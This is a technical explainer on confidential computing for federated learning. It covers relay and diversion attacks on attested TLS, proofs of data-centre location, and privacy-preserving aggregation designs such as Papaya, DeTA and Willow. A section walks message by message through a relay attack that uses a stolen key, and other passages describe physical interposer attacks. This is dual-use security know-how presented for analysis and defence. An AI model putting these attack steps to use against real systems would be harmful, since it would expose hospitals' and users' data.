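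An interposer attack is a fairly remote risk for hospitals that trust a cloud provider but worry about intruders in its systems, because the intruder would also need access to the building. Equipment costing $159 or $1,000 is not a serious obstacle for a participant that runs its own server and wants to cheat, although the attack still takes considerable skill.

Open networks are the hardest to protect, because they admit any machine with a valid attestation report. Chuang and colleagues found that many blockchain applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the machine's operator, even though vendors expect the operator to provide physical security. WireTap recommends that such networks stop letting arbitrary participants join as trusted nodes. A public training network that accepts volunteers' computers would have the same problem.

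Sakurai proposes that organisations certify the individual processors they manage, so that clients can reject machines from unknown locations. This excludes an attacker who works on a computer at home, but Sakurai's threat model assumes that no attacker can physically reach the organisation's own machines.

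## Attesting the right machine: diversion attacks on attested connections

TEE.fail and DDRop let an attacker produce false attestation reports, but a genuine report can also mislead a client. A report identifies a program but doesn't show that the client is connected to it. A hospital can therefore verify an honest aggregator and still encrypt its update for someone else's machine.

In attested TLS, a confidential service sends the attestation report while setting up a connection with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects websites. Many confidential services work this way. In ordinary TLS, a certificate shows the client which server it has reached. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that attested TLS protocols replace this check with a check of the server's software, so the client never verifies the server's identity.

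In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the connection to another TEE running the same software, perhaps one the attacker has already compromised. In a relay attack, the attacker's own server answers the client and presents a report from an honest TEE.

### A relay attack, message by message

TLS begins with a Diffie–Hellman exchange, after which the server uses a private key to sign the messages exchanged so far. In a common form of attested TLS, the attestation report includes the matching public key and the client's nonce. Suppose the attacker controls the network and has obtained the aggregator's private key.

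1. The hospital sends a nonce and its half of the Diffie–Hellman exchange. The attacker routes them to its own server.
2. The attacker's server opens a separate connection to the honest aggregator and passes on the hospital's nonce.
3. The aggregator returns a genuine report that includes the nonce and its public key.
4. The attacker's server forwards the report to the hospital with its own half of the Diffie–Hellman exchange, and signs the messages with the aggregator's private key.
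5. The hospital checks the report's certificates, measurement, nonce and public key. Everything matches, so it encrypts its update with a secret that it shares with the attacker's server.
6. The attacker reads the update and can pass it on to the aggregator, unless the aggregator also authenticates the hospital. Training then continues normally.

The host already controls the network, so the private key is the main obstacle to diverting the connection. If the report includes only the nonce, the attacker doesn't need that key, because it can sign with its own. If the aggregator creates a new key pair for each connection, the attacker has to steal the key before the hospital's connection attempt times out.

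Security analysts disagree about how hard it is to steal the key. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* lists physical access, advanced side channels and transient-execution attacks as the ways to get it. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues argue in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026) that physical access is unnecessary, and they add poor random numbers to the list. If the host clones or rolls back a program's random-number generator, the program may create the same key twice. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could also return insufficiently random values while signalling success, though nobody has shown that this exposed a key in an attested TLS product.

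An attacker who can steal a key from a TEE still benefits from the relay, because side channels are much better at extracting a key of a few dozen bytes than a whole update. With the relay, the stolen key gives the attacker access to everything the hospital sends over the connection.

The cuckoo attack on security chips works similarly. Malware on a computer forwards the user's challenge to a TPM in another machine, and that TPM correctly reports that its own machine is clean. In both attacks the signature is valid, but the user has no evidence that the signing hardware belongs to the machine they are using. Someone sitting at a computer could compare the chip's key with a label on the case, which a remote client cannot do.

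### Seven ways to bind a report to a connection

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined whether putting different values in the report would prevent relay attacks. They modelled seven options in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks. For every report $e$, they required that

$$\mathrm{Client}(e, x) \wedge \mathrm{Server}(e, y) \Rightarrow x = y$$

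This means that if the client accepts a report on a connection with key $x$, and the server issued that report on a connection with key $y$, then $x$ and $y$ must be the same. A relay attack breaks this rule because the hospital and the aggregator each share a key with the attacker, not with each other.

The researchers applied the rule to three secrets that TLS produces in turn: the Diffie–Hellman secret, the handshake key that protects the rest of the set-up, and the application key that protects the data. The early exporter in the table below is a value that both sides derive from the client's first message.

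| What the report includes | Where it appears | Latest secret it is tied to |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, before an update | None |
| Separate attestation nonce | No known product | None |
| Early exporter | No known product | Diffie–Hellman secret |
| Server's public key | No known product | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No known product | Diffie–Hellman secret |
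| Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, Meta's updated design | None |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | A draft internet standard | Diffie–Hellman secret |

None of the seven options tied the attestation report to the application key, and the researchers found relay attacks on all of them. Their improved version tied the report to the handshake key, but still not to the application key.

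Binding the report to the application key during the handshake is difficult because the key depends on every message up to the end of the server's part of the handshake, including the one that carries the report. The report would therefore have to contain a value that depends on the report itself. If the server attests after the handshake, it can include a value derived from the completed connection.

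The researchers modelled only connections in which the server proves itself to the client, and make no claims about mutual attestation. They started from a version of the protocol that already prevented diversion, so the relay attacks do not depend on vulnerability to diversion.

### Affected products and the search for a standard

The best-known affected product is Private Processing, which runs AI models on WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an earlier, related flaw in it that would have let an attacker who compromised one session reuse that session's report indefinitely to run a fake server. Meta then added the client's nonce to every report, which stops an attacker from reusing an old report but not from relaying a new one.

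Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes reports that include both the nonce and a public key created for each request. An attacker now needs the matching short-lived private key, which makes the attack harder than with the nonce alone. This combination is still one of the seven options that failed, and Sardar and colleagues continued to list Meta as vulnerable in September 2026.

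Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) shows that the vulnerability record with that number covers only Cocos AI, a platform for computing on several parties' data in confidential VMs, although the number often appears in connection with Meta and Edgeless Systems. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Cocos AI's developers Oina and Miladinovic say they have since tied the attestation report to the handshake key. The company published two more advisories in August, both rated critical.

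Edgeless Systems, whose Contrast software runs confidential containers, published its own advisory in July and a critical one in August. Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast vulnerable in September. That month another company, Privasys, moved attestation from during the handshake to after it.

Sardar and colleagues compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for this. TEE.fail lets an attacker forge attestation reports, but it has no score because the chip makers treat physical attacks as out of scope. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna sells confidential computing software, but its description of the relay attack is fair.

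The Internet Engineering Task Force's SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) working group is working on the problem. One earlier draft standard failed the analysis, and its authors withdrew it in July 2026. The group now has some proposals that attest only after the handshake and others that attest both during and after it. Sardar and colleagues argue that attesting during the handshake as well adds complexity without any security benefit. Sardar helped write one of the proposals for attesting only afterwards, and his talk *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* describes the formal analysis of that proposal as still under way. The researchers believe the proposal can tie a report to the application key, but they have not yet proved it.

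### Workers with identical measurements

A person connecting to a confidential service might notice an unfamiliar address, but in a training cluster, software opens the connections and accepts any peer whose attestation report passes. If 300 workers all connect to one another, they form $300 \times 299 / 2 = 44{,}850$ pairs, and each pair needs two checks.

The workers run the same program, so their measurements are identical. A worker expecting to reach worker 18 will accept a report from worker 203, or from a machine in another building that runs the same software. Sardar and colleagues warn that one compromised TEE anywhere could break the security of all attested TLS connections. In a ring all-reduce, an attacker could divert a worker's connection to the compromised TEE, which would receive partial sums of the gradients and could return false ones with valid authentication tags.

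Admitting only one worker per chip does not help against diversion, because the attacker takes over the connections of workers that the aggregator has already admitted.

A training coordinator could prevent simple diversion by recording each worker's public key and processor identity at the start, then giving every worker the list. When connecting to worker 18, worker 17 would accept only worker 18's key, even if another machine had the right measurement. This would not stop someone who had stolen worker 18's key. The coordinator would also need protection, since anyone who could change the list could add their own machine.

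Guo and colleagues' confidential federated learning system puts attestation reports in TLS certificates and has both sides attest, so it probably needs similar protection. Meta's inference servers also attest to one another over TLS. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changing the application or its TLS library. The TLSLatch tests included mutual attestation, but they ran on processors from the Chinese maker Hygon, not Intel or AMD.

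Training jobs have another reason to attest after the handshake: a connection may stay open for weeks, but the initial report describes the machine only as it was when the connection began. A protocol that can attest over an open connection lets workers repeat the check without reconnecting.

### Tying a confidential VM to a data centre

Tying a report to a connection does not show where the machine is. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) address this in *Proof of Cloud* by combining the TEE's report with evidence from a TPM that a cloud provider has certified as being in its data centre. Most of them work at Flashbots, whose blockchain users often don't know who operates a TEE.

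In the stronger of the two versions they describe, a customer rents an entire physical server and may install malicious host software on it. The client checks the machine as follows.

1. At start-up, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the host's firmware, operating system and virtual TPM software, and records the results in the server's physical TPM.
2. The physical TPM seals the virtual TPM's signing key to those measurements, so altered host software cannot use the key.
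3. The confidential VM puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its own attestation report.
4. The client sends a nonce and receives the VM's report and a statement signed by the virtual TPM.
5. The client verifies one chain of certificates from Intel and another from the cloud provider. It then compares the measurements of the VM's firmware settings and operating system, which appear in both documents.

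The main attack this has to stop is a new form of the cuckoo attack, in which an attacker runs the confidential VM on a computer at home and forwards its TPM requests to an honest server in the cloud. Comparing measurements may not detect this, because the same VM image should produce the same values on both machines. The sealed key prevents the attack if the approved host software answers requests only from VMs on its own machine.

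In the other version, the provider manages the host and runs the virtual TPM. The provider controls both the evidence and the certificates, so the client relies more on the provider's honesty. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker.

Both versions require users to trust the chip maker and also to trust the cloud provider to protect its buildings and certify only its own machines. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from a physical attack. This argument is reasonable for ordinary commercial motives, but insiders and court orders remain a risk.

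The prototype runs on Intel TDX servers in Google Cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the registers for measuring software loaded after launch, so it cannot yet support the full design. Hospitals that train on servers in their own buildings could use the design only if another organisation that their partners trust certified those servers.

### How much a proof of location helps

Proof of Cloud should stop an attacker from diverting a connection to a machine outside the approved data centres, but it does not stop the relay attack on TLS. An attacker who has stolen an honest VM's connection key can forward that VM's proof of location along with its report. Sakurai argues that certifying a machine's owner also protects against relays, because attackers cannot physically reach the machine to steal its key. This holds only if stealing the key requires physical access, which Sardar and colleagues dispute.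 A client therefore needs both a proof of location and a report tied to the connection.

The protection against stolen attestation keys is partial. An attacker with an Intel key extracted with TEE.fail can forge the VM's report but still needs a valid statement from a TPM in the data centre. The attacker might get one by sending the client's nonce to an honest VM there, then combining its TPM statement with a forged report that names the attacker's connection key. Rezabek and colleagues' security proof does not show whether this would work, because it assumes that nobody can forge hardware signatures.

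Proof of Cloud cannot detect physical tampering. If an insider fitted a DDRop interposer to a server in the approved data centre, the TPM would still identify the server correctly and the provider's certificate would still be valid. The design also assumes that nobody tampered with the server before it reached the data centre.

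## Aggregation that does not rely on the enclave alone

Even if a client checks a machine's attestation report, connection and location, its data can still be exposed if someone breaks the TEE. Three designs try to limit what a broken TEE can leak. In Meta's Papaya, an enclave handles only random masks. In DeTA, each of several TEEs receives a shuffled fragment of every update. In a Google design from May 2026, the TEE adds up values that stay encrypted. These designs protect privacy to very different degrees, and all of them can produce a wrong sum if the TEE or the server deviates from the protocol.

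### Papaya keeps updates out of the enclave

*Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Meta built to train models on phones that connect at different times. Each phone sends its update when it finishes, without waiting for the others. Most cryptographic secure aggregation required the phones to form a group and exchange several messages, so Meta used an SGX enclave instead. But moving whole updates into an enclave was slow. For a 20-megabyte model, Huba and colleagues estimated about 650 milliseconds for 100 clients and 6,500 for 1,000, extrapolating from a single transfer.

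Papaya gives the enclave only a 16-byte seed from each client. The client and the enclave each expand this seed into the same mask, a list of random numbers as long as the update. With 100 clients, the enclave receives 1,600 bytes of seeds instead of 2 gigabytes of updates. The enclave still has to generate every mask, so the method reduces the data sent to the enclave but not the enclave's computation.

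1. The enclave prepares the first half of a Diffie–Hellman exchange for each expected client, along with an attestation report. The server forwards one to each client that connects.
2. The client checks the report and a proof that a public log lists the enclave's program. The report also covers the settings, including the minimum number of clients, $t$.
3. The client picks a seed and adds the resulting mask to its update. It sends the server the masked update and the seed, which it encrypts for the enclave.
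4. The server adds the masked update to a running sum and forwards the encrypted seed.
5. The enclave decrypts the seed, regenerates the mask and adds it to its own running sum.
6. When the server has enough updates, it asks for the total of the masks. The enclave releases this total only if it has processed seeds from at least $t$ clients, and then ignores all further messages.
7. The server subtracts the total of the masks and updates the model.

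For updates $v_i$ and masks $m_i$, the server computes

$$\sum v_i = \sum (v_i + m_i) - \sum m_i$$

with all arithmetic modulo a fixed number. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 16, the updates are 5 and 7, and the masks are 3 and 9. The server receives 8 and 0, because $7 + 9 = 16$. Their sum is 8 and the masks add up to 12, so the server computes $8 - 12 = -4$, which is 12 modulo 16, the true sum. As with Slalom's blinding, a masked value on its own reveals nothing, and the modulus must be larger than any possible sum.

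Meta trained a next-word model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. Asynchronous training reached the target about five times as fast as synchronous training, with about an eighth of the communication. This gain did not come from the masks; about half of the speed-up came from updating the model more often, and the rest came from keeping the slowest phones' updates, which the synchronous system discarded. Those phones often had the most data, so the experiments also show that omitting clients can make a model worse even without an attack. For clients with the most data, the synchronous system's model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 73.2, compared with 38.5 for the asynchronous one.

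It is unclear whether Meta still trains models this way. Its later analytics system was inspired by Papaya, but Srinivas and colleagues had the enclave add up clients' reports directly, without masks. Those reports are much smaller than model updates, so they transfer faster.

### When Papaya's enclave or server fails

Papaya's masks protect an update only if nobody has both the masked update and its seed. The server has every masked update, and the enclave has every seed. In the example, a server that learned the first mask could subtract 3 from 8 to get the first client's update. The server's operator also hosts the enclave and is the attacker clients have most reason to fear. If the operator extracts the seeds from the enclave, or forges the enclave's report with a key stolen through TEE.fail, every update is exposed.

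The masks do help against weaker attacks. An outsider who breaks into the enclave but not the server gets only random numbers. The attack that Olive guards against would also fail, because the enclave never receives the updates and its memory accesses therefore reveal nothing about them.

An attacker who can change the enclave's program can make it ignore the threshold and release a single client's mask. Even an intact enclave counts fake clients towards the threshold, so a server that invents $t - 1$ of them can work out the remaining client's update. Noise for differential privacy would limit this leak, but Huba and colleagues left it for future work. *Private Computation Space* (Lei, Abid and colleagues, 2026) also points out that masking doesn't stop someone from inferring whether a particular client or record contributed to the model.

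Papaya also lacks an ordinary attested aggregator's guarantee that the updates are summed correctly, because the server adds the masked updates, subtracts the masks and updates the model outside the enclave. The server can report a sum of 11 when the true sum is 12, and the attestation report would not show the error. The result would also be 11 if the enclave returned 13 instead of 12 as the total of the masks. The server may also leave clients out as long as enough remain, which the protocol's security proof explicitly allows.

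### DeTA splits and shuffles each update

DeTA (Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues, 2024), from IBM Research, is meant for small groups of organisations such as hospitals. It builds on the observation that averaging treats each weight separately, so an aggregator needs neither the whole update nor its original order. *Separation of Powers in Federated Learning* (2021) described an earlier version of this idea.

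Before training, the participants agree on a random map that assigns each weight to one of several aggregators, each in its own confidential VM. They also share a secret key, which determines a new order for the weights in every round. Suppose an aggregator handles weights 2 and 5, and this round's order puts 5 first. Hospital A's changes to weights 2 and 5 are −0.5 and −0.3, so it sends (−0.3, −0.5). Hospital B's are 0.1 and 0.5, so it sends (0.5, 0.1). The aggregator returns the averages (0.1, −0.2), and both hospitals use 0.1 as the change to weight 5 and −0.2 as the change to weight 2.

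An attacker who compromises one of three equal aggregators gets a third of each hospital's numbers in an unknown order. Compromising all three gives the attacker all the numbers, still shuffled. The values are not masked, so the attacker can see how large each hospital's changes are. Shuffling every update the same way also preserves the distances between them, so the attacker can tell which hospitals' updates resemble each other.

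Cheng and colleagues tested three known attacks that reconstruct training images from updates. Given complete updates, two of the attacks produced recognisable copies of 66.6 and 83.7 per cent of 1,000 small images. They produced none when given 60 per cent of each update, or complete updates in shuffled order. The third attack also failed, on 50 larger images. All three were designed for complete, ordered updates, so the tests don't show how well an attack designed for fragments would work.

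The protection has two weak points. First, DeTA assumes that all participants are honest, but every participant knows the map and the key, so one dishonest hospital could help a compromised aggregator put the numbers back in order. Second, the protection is weaker if the attacker obtains the finished model. If the hospitals send complete weights, the averages from the last round are the model's weights. An attacker with a copy of the model could find each average's position in it and probably restore the order of most of each hospital's final update.

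The tests used three aggregators and compared DeTA with a single unprotected one.

| Training task | Time with one aggregator | Time with DeTA | Accuracy with one aggregator | Accuracy with DeTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 participants | 54 s | 76 s | Above 98% | Above 98% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 participants | 157 s | 183 s | 77.0% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 participants | 477 s | 499 s | 76.4% | 81.4% |
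| Scanned documents, 8 participants | 2.46 h | 2.85 h | 86.2% | 83.5% |

Training took 4 to 40 per cent longer. Accuracy was higher in some cases and lower in others, probably because of chance variation between runs, since rearranging numbers doesn't change their average.

DeTA does much less for integrity. A compromised aggregator can corrupt a third of the model by reversing the sign of every average it returns, though it can't target a particular weight. It can also leave a hospital's updates out of that third. Using more aggregators gives an attacker more targets. The prototype ran on second-generation AMD EPYC processors, whose confidential VMs have no integrity guarantee.

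### Willow replaces the enclave with a committee

Google's design builds on cryptography that needs no TEE. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol in which each client sends a single message and a committee helps to decrypt the total.

1. The committee, made up of phones or servers, creates a public key. Its members hold shares of the private key, so no member can decrypt anything alone.
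2. Each client encrypts its update with a fresh key of its own. It then encrypts this key with the committee's public key, and sends both ciphertexts to the server.
3. The server adds up the encrypted updates and, separately, the encrypted keys.
4. The committee decrypts only the total of the keys.
5. The server uses this total to decrypt the total of the updates.

Step 5 works because the encryption preserves addition for both keys and updates. In simplified form, a client with update $x_i$ and key $k_i$ computes

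$$c_i = a k_i + p e_i + x_i \pmod q$$

where $a$, $p$ and $q$ are public and $e_i$ is a small random error. Without the errors, an attacker could find the keys by solving ordinary equations. With them, finding the keys is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

This example uses the updates 5 and 7 again, with $a = 100$, $p = 16$ and $q = 1{,}009$. The first client has key 2 and error 1, and sends $200 + 16 + 5 = 221$. The second has key 3 and error 2, and sends $300 + 32 + 7 = 339$. The server adds these to get 560. The committee reveals that the keys add up to 5, so the server subtracts $100 \times 5$ and gets 60. Dividing 60 by 16 leaves a remainder of 12, the true sum of the updates. These numbers are far too small to be secure. In the real scheme, $a$, the keys and the errors are polynomials with thousands of coefficients.

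The work of Willow's committee, like the amount of data that Papaya's enclave receives, doesn't grow with the length of the updates. Papaya's enclave holds every client's seed, while Willow's committee decrypts only the sum of the keys. Individual keys stay secret unless at least half of the committee colludes with the server.

A dishonest server could ask the committee to decrypt one client's key instead of the total. Willow's stronger version therefore adds verifiers, which check that the total contains each client's key no more than once. The server could also use a fake client to cancel out other keys. In the example, it could turn the encryption of 2 into an encryption of −2 without knowing the number, and submit it as a third client's key. The total would then be $2 + 3 - 2 = 3$, which is the second client's key. Willow prevents this by requiring each client to prove that it knows its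 own key.

In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the security argument for those proofs and showed what stronger property the proofs need. In their version, with 8 million clients, the committee checks a proof of less than 60 kilobytes in under a second, about 100,000 times faster than in Willow.

For an update with 100,000 entries, a Willow client uploads less than 500 kilobytes and the server spends 407 milliseconds processing it. A round with 6,500 clients, as in Gboard's training, would take about 44 minutes of server computation, which several machines could share. Gboard's largest model has a hundred times as many entries as this update. *DisAgg* (2026) notes that the committee must take part in two rounds of setup and two of decryption, and *OPA* (2024), which proposes a rival protocol, questions whether Willow can handle training over many rounds.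 Google seems to have used Willow for such training, since Daly and colleagues list it among the protections in Google's earlier federated learning system.

### Google puts the encrypted sum inside a TEE

Gascón and Raykova's May 2026 design has the same outline as Willow, which they both worked on, though they don't name the protocol. Each phone sends one message with its value encrypted, and the server adds up the ciphertexts and the keys. The design differs from Willow in two main ways. The server's program runs in a TEE, so phones can check it through attestation. The committees, small groups of phones that each serve only occasionally, hold "hints" that help decrypt the total with noise already added for differential privacy.

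Google developed the system for SafetyCore, an Android service that supports on-device warnings about unwanted content. The system will measure how well the classifiers behind these warnings work across many phones. The design covers statistics but not model training.

An attacker who reads all of the TEE's memory should find only encrypted values and the noisy total. The phones' individual values stay secret as long as the committee is honest. Of the three designs, this is the only one that protects those values even if the operator breaks the TEE. But the protection depends on how Google chooses the committees, because an operator who could fill a committee with invented phones would control the committee as well as the TEE.

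It is less clear what happens if an attacker can change the TEE's program. Gascón and Raykova rely on attestation to show that the protocol runs as intended, and they don't mention Willow's verifiers. If the TEE has taken over the verifiers' job, an altered program might send the committee a request to unlock one phone's value instead of a total. Noise would still hide that value if the committee adds it, but not if the altered program does. The announcement doesn't specify which one adds the noise.

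In either case, an altered program could leave phones out or report a false total. Willow's guarantee allows a malicious server to exclude honest clients. This matters little for SafetyCore, because Google wants the statistics and would only be misleading itself. If a group of hospitals used such a protocol for training, whoever controlled the server could give the others a false model.

### What an aggregator gains from seeing the updates

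Aggregating unencrypted updates in a TEE is fast and flexible. In *Private Computation Space*, Lei and colleagues describe a system for farms that copied much of Papaya's design but left out the masks. It adds up the updates in a confidential VM, which increased total training time by less than 2 per cent. They ruled out cryptographic protocols with several rounds because rural internet connections fail too often. Adding noise for differential privacy lowered the score of a model that outlines plants in photographs from 0.85 to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The system doesn't defend against side channels or hardware attacks.

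A TEE that handles unencrypted data can also run programs that can't be reduced to a sum, such as Gboard's training or the language model that sorted Recorder transcripts. But each program may leak in its own way. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, examined Google's own system for counting reports. In one example, the operator submits fake reports that all name Android apps. The encrypted message between two of Google's TEEs is then 190 bytes long if the one real phone reports an Android app already on the list, and 217 bytes long if it reports the same app on an iPhone. The noise added at the end doesn't hide this difference, so Google now adds padding of random length. The paper lists four other side channels as open problems, including memory access patterns. Summing fixed-length ciphertexts should avoid most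 of these leaks, but the simplest form requires a list of all possible entries in advance.

Robust rules are another reason to let the aggregator see individual updates. In the earlier example of five banks, one of which sends a false −3.0, the aggregator can take the median only because it sees each value. With Papaya or Willow, the server learns only the total, −2.2, so it can't find the outlier. Bell-Clark and colleagues believe clients could prove that their values are within an agreed range, which would limit the damage from the false value but not prevent it entirely.

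DeTA supports some robust rules. Each aggregator can take the median of every weight it receives. It can also run Krum because shuffling preserves distances. But the three aggregators apply Krum separately and may choose different hospitals, so the new model can combine parts of several updates. DeTA doesn't support FLTrust, which compares each update with a reference model, because the comparison requires the complete model.

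| Design | What the host learns if it reads the TEE's memory | What the host can do if it changes the TEE's program | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted updates in one TEE | Every update | Produce any result | Any |
| Papaya | Every update | Unmask single updates or produce a wrong sum | None that compare updates |
| DeTA | A shuffled fragment of every update for each broken TEE | Corrupt that TEE's share of the model | Median, Krum and similar rules |
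| Google's 2026 design | Encrypted values, if the committee is honest | Report a false total or omit clients, and possibly unlock single values | None that compare values |

Some groups have to combine methods because not every participant has a TEE. *Practical Secure Aggregation by Combining Cryptography and Trusted Execution Environments* (De Laage, Yuhala and colleagues, 2025) lets each participant choose between a TEE and cryptography. This helps participants, such as hospitals, that lack the hardware or distrust its maker, but those that choose a TEE still have only the TEE to protect their data. The researchers also assume that everyone follows the protocol, and they don't consider side-channel attacks.
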